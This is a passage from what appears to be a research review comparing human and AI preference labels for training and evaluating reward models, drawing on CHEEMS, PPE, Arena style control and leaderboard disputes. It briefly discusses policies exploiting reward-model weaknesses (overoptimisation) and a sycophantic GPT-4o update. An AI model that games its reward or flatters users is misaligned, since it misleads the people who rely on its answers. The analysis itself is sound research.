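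Adding more models to the table would help only to a limited extent, because many of the leading reward models are closely related. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data. Scores from these 20 models therefore give far less information about the effect of labels than scores from 20 independent models would.

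Their own experiments hold more factors constant. They started from one reward model and added a sample of unverified public preference pairs, filtered in different ways. Filtering by AI judges alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be noise. With filtering by people, the score ended 2.3 points above the starting model's. The AI judges did 0.9 points better when they were shown similar pairs that people had already labelled.

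In a second experiment, people's advantage depended heavily on how they worked. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting model by 0.4 points, while labels made under the full protocol improved it by 3.2 points. The full protocol gave annotators AI-drafted written guidance for each pair and let them use search engines and AI assistants, as long as they made the final decision themselves. The labels that helped most were therefore human judgments made with AI help. The average score includes RMB and other benchmarks besides PPE, so these experiments measure the quality of the labels in general and not just agreement with people.

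Skywork's newer models combined human and AI labels on a much larger scale. The main 8-billion-parameter version, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 77.3% on PPE's human preferences, almost ten points above GPT-4o. PPE is public, and the model was trained on public preference data from more than 40 sources, so a lead that large is a good reason to check whether the training data overlaps with the benchmark.

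### A study with both kinds of labels and a human test

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chinese-language reward models, comes closest to a direct test. It includes a benchmark labelled only by humans and a training set with separate human-labelled and AI-labelled parts.

The CheemsBench benchmark uses 1,146 prompts from public datasets and 1,346 real instructions from users, with five answers to each. Annotators compared the answers three at a time, in five overlapping groups. When their choices formed a loop, with A above B, B above C and C above A, an algorithm merged those answers into a tie. The result was a consistent partial ranking for each prompt. In all, the rankings contain about 17,600 pairwise comparisons.

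In the training set, people labelled 37,618 comparisons under the same protocol, and GPT-4o labelled 332,370. Wen and colleagues trained reward models on each part, always starting from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

| Training data | CheemsBench, public prompts | CheemsBench, user instructions | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 85.2% | 82.3% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o labels | 77.8% | 74.3% | 82.2% |
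| GPT-4o labels, balanced for length | 79.0% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o labels, filtered by a human-trained reward model | 83.7% | 82.1% | 90.9% |
| Human labels plus filtered and balanced GPT-4o labels | 85.7% | 83.2% | 91.9% |

A reward model trained on human labels agreed with people 7.4 to 8.0 points more often than reward models trained on AI labels, despite using about a ninth as many comparisons. This gap is near the top of the 2-to-8-point range that Lee and colleagues found with PaLM 2's labels in 2023, and much larger than sampling error on a benchmark of this size.

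Random labelling errors tend to average out over 332,370 AI-labelled comparisons, so a large remaining gap suggests that GPT-4o and the annotators disagreed systematically. One systematic difference was in length. The answers that GPT-4o preferred averaged 458 Chinese and other characters, against 394 for those it rejected, while the answers that people preferred and rejected averaged 440 and 433. Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones recovered one to three points.

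Filtering closed far more of the gap. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on the human labels and used it to remove GPT-4o verdicts that it contradicted. Training on the remaining verdicts narrowed the gap to 1.5 points on public prompts and 0.2 points on user instructions. Most of GPT-4o's labels were evidently usable once the researchers had used a fairly small number of human labels to identify which ones to drop. But the filtered data no longer counts as purely AI-labelled, because human preferences determined which verdicts stayed.

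Two features of the study favour the human labels. The training and test labels came from the same annotation protocol, so the human-labelled model could also learn patterns specific to that protocol, an advantage Lee and colleagues noted in their own experiment. The two parts also use different numbers of prompts, 3,260 and 27,861, so the comparison doesn't simply swap the labels on identical pairs. But the human-labelled model also beat the unfiltered GPT-4o one by 7.5 points on RewardBench, and patterns specific to the protocol can't explain that lead because these annotators had no part in that benchmark.

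The same paper's comparisons between existing datasets look quite different. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct separately on several public English datasets and tested each resulting model on CheemsBench.

| Dataset | Who chose the preferred answers | Public prompts | User instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 76.8% | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers | 75.3% | 74.0% |
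| Arena conversations | Arena users | 74.5% | 71.8% |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 71.6% | 66.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Contractors | 71.3% | 73.6% |

Training on UltraFeedback gave the best results on people's labels, and training on Nectar gave the worst on user instructions, although GPT-4 labelled both datasets. The two differ in their prompts, in the models that wrote the answers and in how GPT-4 judged those answers. These differences evidently matter at least as much as whether a person or an AI labelled the data. This may be why comparisons of finished models, such as Starling against Nemotron, have inconsistent results, while human labels do better in experiments that hold more factors fixed.

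The original Skywork Gemma model, trained on mostly AI-made labels, did no worse than NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model on CheemsBench, a third set of human judgments. It scored 75.4% on public prompts and 74.8% on user instructions, compared with 75.0% and 72.2% for NVIDIA's model.

*CHEEMS* shows that a reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels scores lower than one trained on human labels when people label the benchmark. A full test of inflation would also compare the two models on a benchmark labelled by GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues did make a GPT-4o-labelled version of CheemsBench, but they used it to study how well benchmark scores predict the quality of the answers a reward model selects. They had each of 26 open reward models pick the best of 32 answers, and the human-labelled version predicted the quality of the chosen answers better than the GPT-4o-labelled one, even on MT-Bench,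 where GPT-4o judged quality. They don't report how the two reward models from the training experiment score on the GPT-4o-labelled version. If the GPT-4o-trained model scored higher there, changing only the source of the gold labels would have reversed the two models' ranking.

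## Whether human votes are an independent standard

The experiments so far have measured AI labels against human verdicts. A third position is that people and AI judges are too alike for human verdicts to be an independent standard. Both tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, so a benchmark with human gold labels can repeat part of the error its builders wanted to expose.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) concludes from existing preference data that people and GPT-4 both prefer length, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and that GPT-4's preference is usually stronger. In about 50,000 Arena votes by people, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones. The gaps were larger in GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval, where preferred answers averaged 325 words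 and rejected ones 239, and bold text appeared in 42.8% and 16.8% respectively.

In the earlier notation, a judge's score was $J = H + e$, where $H$ is how much people like an answer and $e$ is the judge's own taste. The third position splits $H$ again:

$$H = Q + s, \qquad J = Q + s + e$$

Here $Q$ is the quality of the answer and $s$ is a preference for certain presentation that people and the judge share. Human votes can expose $e$, but a reward model that has learned $s$ gets credit for it on both kinds of benchmark. Zhang and colleagues add that this matters even if one counts $s$ as part of human preference. A policy can add bold text far more easily than it can improve its content, so training tends to amplify the formatting. Reward models also learn such preferences from little data. When the team added pairs favouring bold text, equal to 0.7% of the training data, the reward model's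 preference for the bold version of an otherwise identical answer rose from 57.5% to 88%.

The counts are weaker evidence than that experiment. The Arena and AlpacaEval data contain different answers by different models, and if better models also format more, the counts reflect answer quality as well as a taste for formatting. Zhang and colleagues also report that GPT-4 favors emojis and links while people don't, but in their Arena data the preferred answers contained both slightly more often than the rejected ones. GPT-4's labels don't always show a stronger taste for formatting than human votes do. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty and other qualities separately, bold text appeared in 3.2% of preferred answers and 2.6% of rejected ones, a smaller ratio than in the Arena votes. The instructions a labeller gets may matter as much as whether the labeller is a person.

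### What the length results in PPE mean

On PPE's Arena votes, a model that always picks the longer answer scored slightly higher (59.8%) than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (59.3%), which was trained on human labels. In an appendix, Frick and colleagues also report accuracy on the pairs where the voter chose the shorter answer.

We can estimate the approximate accuracy on the remaining pairs from these numbers. The length-only model scored 6.1% rather than zero on the "shorter won" pairs, presumably because the two measures of length differ slightly. Given that score, its overall accuracy implies that the shorter answer won between 39% and 43% of the decisive votes. The estimates below assume that people picked the shorter answer 41% of the time and the longer answer 59%.

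| Scorer | Source of labels | All votes | Shorter answer won | Longer answer won (estimate) | How often it picks the longer answer (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as a judge | – | 67.7% | 52.7% | 78% | 65% |
| Starling-RM-34B | GPT-4 | 62.9% | 39.2% | 79% | 72% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Mostly another reward model | 62.4% | 54.7% | 68% | 59% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | Partly GPT-4 | 62.0% | 39.8% | 77% | 70% |
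| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | People | 59.3% | 62.7% | 57% | 49% |
| Starling-RM-7B | GPT-4 | 58.9% | 38.6% | 73% | 68% |

A model can therefore score near 60% on these votes without understanding the answers. The length-only model scored slightly higher, at 61.3%, on pairs whose answers were similar. Nemotron's 59.3% must come from something other than a preference for length, because it picked the longer answer about half the time.

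The three reward models trained wholly or partly on GPT-4's labels picked the longer answer about 70% of the time, compared with 59% for people. This fits *CHEEMS*, where GPT-4o also favoured longer answers more than people did. However, the sample is small, and two of the three models came from the same team. The Skywork model, whose labels also came mostly from an AI, picked the longer answer about as often as people did, so training on AI labels doesn't always make a model favour longer answers more than people do.

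The votes themselves determine which pairs are in the "shorter won" column, so a model that always picked the shorter answer, regardless of quality, would score about 94% there. Nemotron's lead on those pairs shows that it is less influenced by length than Starling, not that it has better judgment. The full set favours models that prefer longer answers, because the longer answer won more often. If both kinds of pair counted equally, Starling-RM-34B would score about 59% and Nemotron about 60%. Starling's 3.6-point lead on the full set, which looked like evidence that AI labels do no harm, therefore depends on how often the longer answer won. GPT-4o would still lead both by about six points with that equal weighting, so length doesn't fully explain its agreement with voters.

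### How often annotators agree

Disagreement between annotators, as well as their shared taste, limits human gold labels. Zeng and colleagues, who built LLMBar, cite annotator agreement of 66% in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, compared with 94% among experts on LLMBar's pairs. They argue that in many ordinary pairs neither answer is objectively better, so the label records one person's taste, perhaps for a longer answer. A judge that matches such labels may still fail on questions with a right answer, such as whether a reply follows the instruction or gets its facts right. Zeng and colleagues therefore edited or discarded every pair without an objectively better answer.

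The contrast between the three figures is smaller than it appears. Zeng and colleagues compare the two low figures with a random baseline of 50%, but the MT-Bench figure includes ties, which lowers the baseline to 33%. Without ties, agreement on MT-Bench was 81%. AlpacaFarm's 66% is agreement with the majority of three people, not with one other person. The 94% is high partly because the team had removed pairs on which people would reasonably disagree.

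Random disagreement among voters lowers every reward model's measured accuracy, but with enough votes the better model still comes out ahead. Each PPE pair has a single vote, so even a model that always predicted what most users preferred would score below 100%, and there is no way to tell from single votes how far below. A shared taste for length is a different problem because it can change which model comes out ahead, as it did for Starling and Nemotron. A high agreement rate doesn't rule out this bias, because annotators who all pick the longer answer agree perfectly.

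Objective criteria deal with both problems, but they cover only part of what people ask for. For example, checking whether two decent poems follow the instruction can't settle which one is better.

### How style control adjusts Arena scores

Arena's operators have tried to separate presentation from the rest of a model's score. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method, called style control, when the research organisation LMSYS ran the site. It takes the Bradley-Terry model behind the ordinary Arena score and adds terms for the difference in style between the two answers:

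$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models. The four $z_k$ compare the answers on length in tokens and on the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Each is a relative difference, $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$, standardised across all the votes, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients $\gamma_k$ together. The adjusted score predicts how often a model would win if its answers always matched its rival's in length and formatting, with everything else unchanged.

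Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while the three formatting coefficients were between 0.019 and 0.031. In an otherwise even contest, an answer one standard deviation longer on this scale would win about 56% of the time. The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

However, the regression can't separate padding from substance. If a model wins because it works through a problem step by step, its answer is both longer and better, and the regression attributes some of those wins to length. LMSYS gives this example and notes that the analysis is observational. Conversely, any style the regression doesn't measure still affects the score. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extends the method to emojis and positive or negative tone, with the same caveat. *Similar Models, Broken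 Odds* (2026) finds that the same gap in scores can correspond to a different win rate when two models resemble each other. Style control shifts the scores but doesn't address this problem.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) tested whether such adjustments make a ranking more accurate, using about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In a regression that included all the study's measures of formatting, length and language, an answer had 11% higher odds of winning if it had one standard deviation more bold text. The same increase in length went with 8% higher odds, and in vocabulary variety with 17%. Adjusting for all these measures moved 36 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

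Adjusting the ranking did not improve its agreement with capability tests that don't use votes, although one might expect an improvement if the adjustment removed a bias. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.703 after controlling for formatting and 0.635 after controlling for length and language as well. Controlling for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with each of the seven capability benchmarks in the study, though each difference could be due to chance. Users may also value things that capability tests don't measure. The study therefore does not settle whether presentation biases the votes or is part of a good answer, and it recommends publishing both rankings.

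Style control can greatly change a model's rank. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

### Disputes over how Arena collects its votes

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately on Arena and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Because the scores are noisy, the highest of many will be too high even if all the versions are equally good. The researchers demonstrated this by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose this.

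LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two scores are within each other's margins of error (around 20 points). It puts the advantage from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, an Arena score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good entries would score 14 points too high on average. The operators also said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would mark its models' scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after release.

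Fresh votes remove the effect of luck on a model's score, but not the effect of any tailoring to Arena's voters. In April 2025, for example, Arena's operators acknowledged that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). They said Meta should have made that clearer, and they changed their policies as a result.

Singh and colleagues tried to measure how much a developer could gain by training on Arena data. Raising the share of this data in a fine-tuning mix from 0% to 70% lifted a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge, not human labels. The objection is fair, since an AI's verdicts can't show that a model has overfitted to human votes.

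The two sides also disagree about whether tailoring is bad. The Decoder quotes the operators as saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues instead that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive a model is to typical users on typical questions. The disagreement matters for reward models because their scores help train a policy that people will use for other things.

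The voters also do not represent everyone who uses AI. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that Arena data come only from people who chose to use the site and to vote. The operators of the French arena say in *compar:IA* (2026) that some users may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. They regard many such effects as ordinary tendencies of human judgment rather than labelling errors, and therefore as hard to remove when collecting votes.

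Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on models that didn't change between May 2023 and August 2024. In 14 pairs of models with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers arrived with higher standards. People evidently judge AI answers partly against other AI answers they have seen. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share stayed flat. Gold labels for which answer is better should therefore stay accurate longer than labels for whether an answer is acceptable.

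### What voters choose and what they would endorse

One reply to the complaints about length is that if people like long answers, length is part of the preference a reward model is supposed to learn. A user who wants more detail isn't making a mistake, even though GPT-4 also scores detailed answers higher. On this view, style control discards real information, and Nemotron's insensitivity to length is a defect.

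The reply is right that nobody can classify all of $s$ as error, but the votes don't support a general rule that longer is better. People chose the shorter answer in about two-fifths of PPE's decisive votes. In the French data, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers and 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. Users seem to want enough detail and then care much less about more. A reward model that gives a fixed bonus per unit of length can match most of these votes and still train a policy to write answers well beyond the length where more detail matters much to users.

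A vote also records a choice that the voter may have made after little reading. The choice that matters for training may be the one they would stand by after reading both answers in full, checking the facts and trying out the advice. Voters could easily still prefer a more detailed answer after doing all this, but they shouldn't still prefer a well-presented falsehood. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and AI judges compare deliberately flawed answers, and answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. If raters missed the errors, their votes don't show that they prefer to be misinformed.

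Some evidence suggests that presentation matters less when people judge more carefully, but none of it is conclusive. In the French data, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning after a single exchange and 3.1% after several. Users who have seen more of a model's work may rely less on formatting, but they also chose to continue the conversation, so they may differ from other users in other ways. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social skills in role play, gave its annotators detailed criteria and made them justify every choice. The longer answer won only 51% of the time, but role-play answers tend to be short, so the answers may have differed little in length.

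People who judge more carefully can also become less independent of AI. The Skywork annotators whose labels helped most worked with AI-drafted guidance, and some MT-Bench labellers were willing to change their votes after reading GPT-4's reasoning. Those labellers may have noticed something they had missed, or they may have adopted GPT-4's preferences. Careful human judgment is a better check on an AI judge when it relies on sources and tests that the judge didn't supply.

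An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by showing voters the same content with randomly varied formatting, then asking them to vote again after checking both answers. LMSYS announced plans for randomised trials of length and formatting in 2024. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for arenas to run them.

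## Whether people prefer the language models these reward models train

Developers use a reward model to train a policy, so the decisive test is whether people prefer the resulting policy. Pairwise accuracy on Arena votes is a less direct test, because Arena's pairs contain answers by many different chat models. During training, the reward model compares answers that the policy itself wrote, which are often close in quality, and the policy shifts towards whatever scores highest. A mistake that barely lowers the reward model's accuracy can do a lot of harm if the policy learns to exploit it.

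Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect without paying for human votes. They let one reward model, the "gold" model, play the part of people. Its labels trained other reward models, the proxies, and the team optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve

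$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

where $d$ measures how far optimisation has moved the policy $\pi$ from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, although the proxy's own score keeps rising. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't show where the peak is. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since the reward model is learned from data that captures people's preferences incompletely.

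Few teams run the full test because it takes a lot of computing and human work. For Wang and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter models, training a Bradley-Terry reward model took 8 node-hours (a node has eight high-end chips), and training a policy with REINFORCE took 64. People then have to compare the policy's answers with those of other models.

The choice of people and questions also matters. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and withdrew it within days. According to the RLHF Book lecture, expert testers had said beforehand that the model "felt off", but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release tested for sycophancy.

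### The PPE experiment

Frick and colleagues ran the largest public test of this kind in September 2024, as part of their work on PPE. They started with 8,000 prompts: 7,000 from Arena users, 500 from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 500 from the training set of a mathematics benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, at varying levels of randomness so that the answers would differ.

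Nine reward models then each scored all 128,000 answers. For every prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen answer. The rejected answer came from a randomly drawn place in the reward model's ranking, and the team used the same draw for all nine models. The nine resulting training sets had the same prompts and pool of answers, and differed only in how the reward models had ranked those answers. The team trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set with DPO, using identical settings.

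This design is useful for studying labels because Llama wrote every training answer, so a reward model could influence its policy only by choosing among Llama's answers. No policy could pick up GPT-4's phrasing by imitating GPT-4's text, which was the main way preference leakage occurred in the experiments of Li, Sun and colleagues.

The nine policies and three unmodified Llama models then competed on Arena for six days. Users didn't see the models' names until they had voted. They cast 12,190 votes, about 2,030 for each model, and at least half of the voters voted only once. (The paper gives 6,120 voters both for this experiment and for PPE's separate set of 16,038 comparisons. The figure fits the average of 1.99 votes per person here, so the other use may be a slip.)

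| Reward model that chose the answers | Source of its own labels | Arena score of the policy | 95% interval | Change from Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | Not given in the PPE paper | 1216 | 1206–1226 | +38 |
| Athene-RM-8B | Not given in the PPE paper | 1209 | 1199–1219 | +31 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | People and AI | 1204 | 1194–1212 | +26 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | Partly GPT-4 | 1200 | 1191–1209 | +22 |
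| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | People and AI, including GPT-4 | 1189 | 1181–1198 | +11 |
| *None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct)* | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Mostly ArmoRM, some people | 1176 | 1166–1185 | −2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Mostly ArmoRM, some people | 1173 | 1163–1182 | −5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | People and AI | 1173 | 1163–1182 | −5 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | People | 1172 | 1163–1180 | −6 |

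With a 38-point lead, people would prefer the Athene policy's answer to the original model's in about 55% of comparisons, a substantial gain for such a short training run. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, nearly nine times as large, scored 1228, so training with the best reward model closed three quarters of the gap between the two sizes. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the previous version of the small model, scored 1152.

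The intervals of the top four policies don't overlap with the original model's. ArmoRM's interval does, and its gain of 11 points has a standard error of roughly 6, so the gain could be due to chance. The remaining four policies are indistinguishable from the original model. For Nemotron, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 18 points to a gain of about 6.

### What the results mean for AI labels

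The OffsetBias reward model was trained partly on data that GPT-4 wrote and checked, and people preferred the policy trained with it. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was trained on human ratings, but people didn't prefer its policy to the original. The first result would be hard to explain if AI labels taught reward models only preferences peculiar to GPT-4. A developer therefore can't tell whether a reward model will produce a better policy just from knowing whether humans or an AI labelled its training data.

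The experiment can't show which source of labels is better on average. Only one of the nine reward models was trained on human labels alone, and it also differs from the others in size, design and the instructions its labellers followed. None of the nine is known to have been trained on GPT-4's labels alone. The two Starling reward models were, but Frick and colleagues measured only their accuracy and left them out of the policy training.

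The 28-point difference between OffsetBias and Nemotron may have nothing to do with who chose the labels, because other factors can produce a gap that large. The two InternLM2 reward models come from the same developer and differ in size, yet the smaller one's policy finished 31 points above the larger one's. The range across all nine policies is 44 points.

ArmoRM scored most of the Skywork training data, so the Skywork models learned largely from its preferences, yet their policies finished 13 and 16 points below ArmoRM's. Those gaps are only just large enough to be unlikely by chance, but they too suggest that a reward model doesn't simply pass on the quality of its labeller.

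Presentation doesn't explain the ranking either. With style control, the gain from training with Athene-RM-70B shrinks from 38 points to 32, and the gain with OffsetBias from 22 to 20. The model trained with Nemotron still scores slightly below the original, at 1170 against 1177, so it didn't lose merely because Nemotron rewards long answers less than Arena's voters do.

Frick and colleagues acknowledge several limits, including that they tested only one starting model and trained it with DPO, an offline method. The policy learned from answers collected before training and never received scores for new ones. An online method such as PPO or REINFORCE keeps generating answers, so it has far more opportunity to find a reward model's weak points, but it can also get more out of a good reward model. When Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama on their human preference data with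 DPO, its Arena-Hard score fell from 55.7 to 52.8, while REINFORCE with their reward model raised it to 85.0. This DPO run isn't equivalent to PPE's, because it used ready-made answers and PPE's policies used their own, but Nemotron's poor result in PPE might not carry over to an online method.

There is also a conflict of interest, because four of the seven people credited with Athene are among PPE's nine authors. Three of those four also worked on Starling. The votes were blind, so the overlap could not have swayed individual voters. But the training prompts and the voters both came from Arena, so the Athene reward models may have been unusually well suited to this test.

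### Which benchmark scores predicted the policies' success

In PPE, Frick and colleagues wanted an inexpensive test that predicts which reward model will train the best policy, so they compared the nine Arena scores with a range of benchmark results. Pairwise accuracy on human votes predicted the scores best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. A Pearson correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfect linear relation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Scoring each reward model on its weakest kinds of prompt, instead of by its average, raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a reward model has to be sound in every area because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one of them.

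Nine models are too few to estimate such a correlation precisely. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 is about 0.2 to 0.95. The 0.80 figure is probably too high because it is the highest of many correlations the team examined. The overall accuracies and Arena scores in the paper's tables give a correlation of 0.71, mostly because of the two Athene models, which have the highest accuracies and the best policies. The correlation among the other seven is only 0.28.

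A reward model's agreement with Arena votes is only loosely related to the quality of the policy it trains. OffsetBias agreed with 59.1% of votes, slightly less than Nemotron and less than a rule that always picks the longer answer, yet it trained a clearly better policy than Nemotron did. It did much better on PPE's other test, which checks whether a reward model prefers correct answers to questions in mathematics, science, coding and similar fields. Among the reward models, only Athene-RM-70B scored higher on that test. But across all nine models, accuracy on the correctness test predicted the Arena scores less well than accuracy on votes did.

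A reward model's ability to rank whole chat models correctly barely predicted whether people would prefer the policy trained with it. Skywork's Gemma model had ranked PPE's 20 chat models almost exactly as people did, but its policy gained nothing. DPO depends on telling apart two answers by the same policy, and a reward model can rank 20 different chat models correctly without that ability. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* therefore suggests that accuracy on individual pairs may be the better measure for choosing a reward model to train with, and rank correlation for choosing a judge to compare models.

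RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the human results. Wang and colleagues list RewardBench scores for only two of the reward models, Skywork's Gemma model (93.8) and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (92.0). Both scores were near the top of the leaderboard, but both models finished in the bottom three on Arena.

This doesn't prove that circular labels had corrupted RewardBench. GPT-4's grades decided only 3.5% of its pairs, and a large part of the benchmark tests safety and code, which casual Arena voters reward less directly. Frick and colleagues also picked popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench, and within such a narrow group a useful measure can easily show no correlation, or a negative one. Still, in late 2024 a developer choosing among the leading reward models couldn't rely on RewardBench to find the one that would train the language model people preferred.

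### Policies with AI-judged scores and Arena scores

PPE has no AI-judged scores for its nine policies, so it can't show whether GPT-4 would have ranked them differently. Several publicly released policies have scores from both human and AI judges. Their developers used different methods and starting models, so they are case studies rather than a controlled comparison.

| Policy | Source of preference labels | AI-judged result | Result with Arena's voters |
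|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta | GPT-4 | 7.34 on MT-Bench, against 6.86 for Llama-2-70B-chat | 1045, against 1069 for Llama-2-70B-chat (December 2023) |
| Starling-LM-7B-alpha | GPT-4 | 8.09 on MT-Bench | Among the strong small models (December 2023) |
| Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO | ArmoRM | AlpacaEval 2 up from 51.1% to 72.4% | Up from 36th to 25th (September 2024) |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct | People | First on three benchmarks | 9th, or 26th with style control (October 2024) |

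The oldest case is Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face fine-tuned on dialogues written by ChatGPT and then trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. Hugging Face's *Upload leaderboard_table_20240629.csv* (2024), a copy of Arena's own table, lists Zephyr's MT-Bench score as 7.34, about half a point above Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat. But in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), voters rated the Meta model 24 points higher. Each model had more than 8,000 votes, so chance is unlikely to explain the voters' preference.

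GPT-4 both labelled Zephyr's preference data and graded its answers, so the reversal is what we would expect if the shared judge had inflated Zephyr's score. But the difference in questions may explain it just as well. Llama-2-70B-chat is ten times larger than Zephyr and presumably knows more, and thousands of users asking whatever they like are more likely to expose gaps in a small model's knowledge than MT-Bench's 80 questions are.

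There is less human evidence for Starling. LMSYS named it among four small models with impressive results for their size, but the list also included OpenChat-3.5, the model Starling was built on, so Starling's inclusion doesn't show that training on GPT-4's labels made people like the model more. Starling's MT-Bench grade was also less exceptional than Zhu and colleagues reported, because a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from the same month scored 8.32 in Arena's table.

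Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO is more informative because its starting model was on Arena too. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, propose a variant of DPO that replaces the implicit reward with

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

which is the policy's average log-probability per token, where $|y|$ is the answer's length. This removes the need for a reference model and limits the incentive to write longer answers. For the Gemma version, Google's Gemma-2-9B-it wrote up to five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and ArmoRM, which had learned partly from GPT-4's ratings, picked the best and the worst.

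With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 21 points to 72.4%, compared with 55.0% for a newer version of GPT-4 Turbo, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 40.8% to 59.1%. The average AlpacaEval answer grew by only about 17%, and plain DPO on the same kind of data reached a win rate of 67.8%, so most of the gain came from the labels rather than the new algorithm. Meng and colleagues used only automatic benchmarks during development. They then submitted the finished model to Arena, where it climbed eleven places and became the highest-ranked model with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

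So people agreed that training had improved the model, but not that it was better than GPT-4 Turbo's newer version or comparable to the leading models. An AI-judged score can correctly show that a model has improved and still greatly overstate the improvement.

The same team's earlier models show that such a score can rise while other abilities decline. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ArmoRM's choices raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 26.0% to 53.7%, but after the release users complained that the model had become worse at other tasks. Meng and colleagues found that its accuracy had dropped from 78.5% to 57.4% on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and from 61.7% to 54.9% on MMLU. When trained with half the learning rate, the model kept nearly all of its mathematics accuracy and still reached 44.6% on AlpacaEval 2. A developer who compared the two versions only by the AI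 judge's scores would have chosen the one that was worse at mathematics. The Gemma model didn't have this problem.

### A human-labelled reward model with the same gap

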